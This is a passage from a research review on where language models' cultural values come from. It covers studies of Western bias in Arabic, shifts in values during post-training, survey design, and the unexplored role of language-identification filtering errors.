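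For most models and dimensions, switching between English and Chinese made no significant difference. Negru and colleagues suspect that the values come more from later training than from web text. They argue that the web is so large and diverse that developers are unlikely to have manipulated the pretraining data substantially. But this argument applies only to deliberate manipulation, and filters can change the balance of a corpus without anyone intending it.

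In a values survey, a developer's decision about how a chatbot should describe itself can look like a cultural value. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than ChatGPT and Gemini did on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. The difference might reflect Chinese text that emphasises modesty, but DeepSeek explained one low rating by writing, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals".

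### Western defaults in Arabic

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested how 16 models filled gaps in Arabic Twitter posts instead of asking them about values. Each gap replaced a name, food, drink or place. Some models suggested alcoholic drinks even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer.

For each sentence, the researchers paired Arab items with Western ones and counted how often the model gave the Western item a higher probability. In sentences that only an Arab item would fit, a good model should score close to 0%, but most models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as in neutral sentences. A score of 50% means that the cultural context had little effect, not that the model prefers Western items overall.

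Even models trained only on Arabic did badly. To find out why, Naous and colleagues trained simple word-sequence models on six Arabic corpora and gave them the same test. Wikipedia produced the most Western results, followed by international news and then web text, while local news and tweets produced the least. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and some Arabic web pages may be machine translations from English. A quality filter that favours pages resembling Wikipedia could therefore make a corpus more Western without removing any particular language, but the study didn't test a filter.

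Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that part of the cultural bias in language models comes from the Arabic language, in which some names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while "lasagna" has only one meaning. When Llama 3.3 had to pick out the place named in an Arabic text, it was right for 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English translations of the same texts, it was right for 99% of Arab places and nearly 100% of Western ones. Models did worst on some of the most frequent Arab names, often because of these double meanings, so more Arabic text would not necessarily fix the problem.

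### Four possible causes

These studies suggest four explanations for the values that models express. They can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Models trained on different text give different answers, even with the same later training. |
| Later training on example answers and human preferences | Answers change between the base model and the finished one. |
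| Developers' choices | Models from the same developer or country resemble each other. |
| Survey design | Answers change with the wording, tone or language of the question. |

The corpus comparison by Naous and colleagues supports the first explanation, because the same simple method gave more Western results on some texts than on others. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) also found that how closely a model matches survey answers depends on the mix of languages in its pretraining text. Pouget and colleagues' experiment with image captions suggests that training data also affects what a model can recognise. None of these studies establishes that pretraining text determines a finished chatbot's opinions.

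The best direct evidence on models' opinions concerns training after the base model is built. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through that training. In one example, the base model was neutral on immigration and the finished model was more supportive. Most of the change in values came from the first stage, in which models learn from example answers. The next stage, in which they learn from people's preferences between answers, usually changed values little, though it could change them when the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different values.

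This makes the example answers a more likely source than the preferences, at least for models trained on data like the study's. It also weakens Tao and colleagues' suggestion that human feedback made GPT-3.5 more secular, although OpenAI's feedback may have differed.

The effect of later training may also be narrow. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained base models further on varied data mixtures and tested them on questions about political parties, education and religion. For Qwen3-8B, average preference strength was about 30 to 35 on questions the training data covered, but 9 to 20 on others. Pretraining could therefore matter more on subjects that later training doesn't cover.

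Developers' choices overlap with later training because developers choose the example answers. The debate statements give some support to developers' choices as an explanation, but the differences among models from the same country are evidence against a simple national pattern. So is the spread among the three Qwen2.5 models, whose vertical positions ranged from −0.60 to 3.96. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) warns that a developer's location is not evidence that a model represents the people who live there.

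Survey design clearly explains much of the variation in individual models' positions, but it explains their shared lean towards self-expression less convincingly. The lean appeared in models from several countries, and the friendly and combative tones on average pushed them further in that direction. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so the lean could still be smaller in other languages.

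A better test would give the same survey to pairs of models with different pretraining text but the same later training, and to pairs with the same pretraining text but different later training. None of these studies tested both kinds of pairs.

### The missing link to filtering errors

None of these studies traces a difference in values to language identification or encoding errors. Most start with finished models, whose developers rarely reveal which pages their filters discarded. Naous and colleagues changed the source of the text but not the errors made in processing it. Naous and Xu counted words in mC4, which CLD3 had sorted by language, but did not check how mislabelled pages affected the results.

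The surveys also concentrate on languages with plenty of text. Jeripity Venkata's prompts were in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Korean and German, none of which has a corpus as small or polluted as those for Wolof or Gilaki. Scripture dominates many small corpora, so if models get their values from pretraining, they might give more religious answers in languages with little text. If the values come mainly from later training, the answers might be much the same as in English. Researchers could start to test this by asking a model the ten map questions in Wolof.
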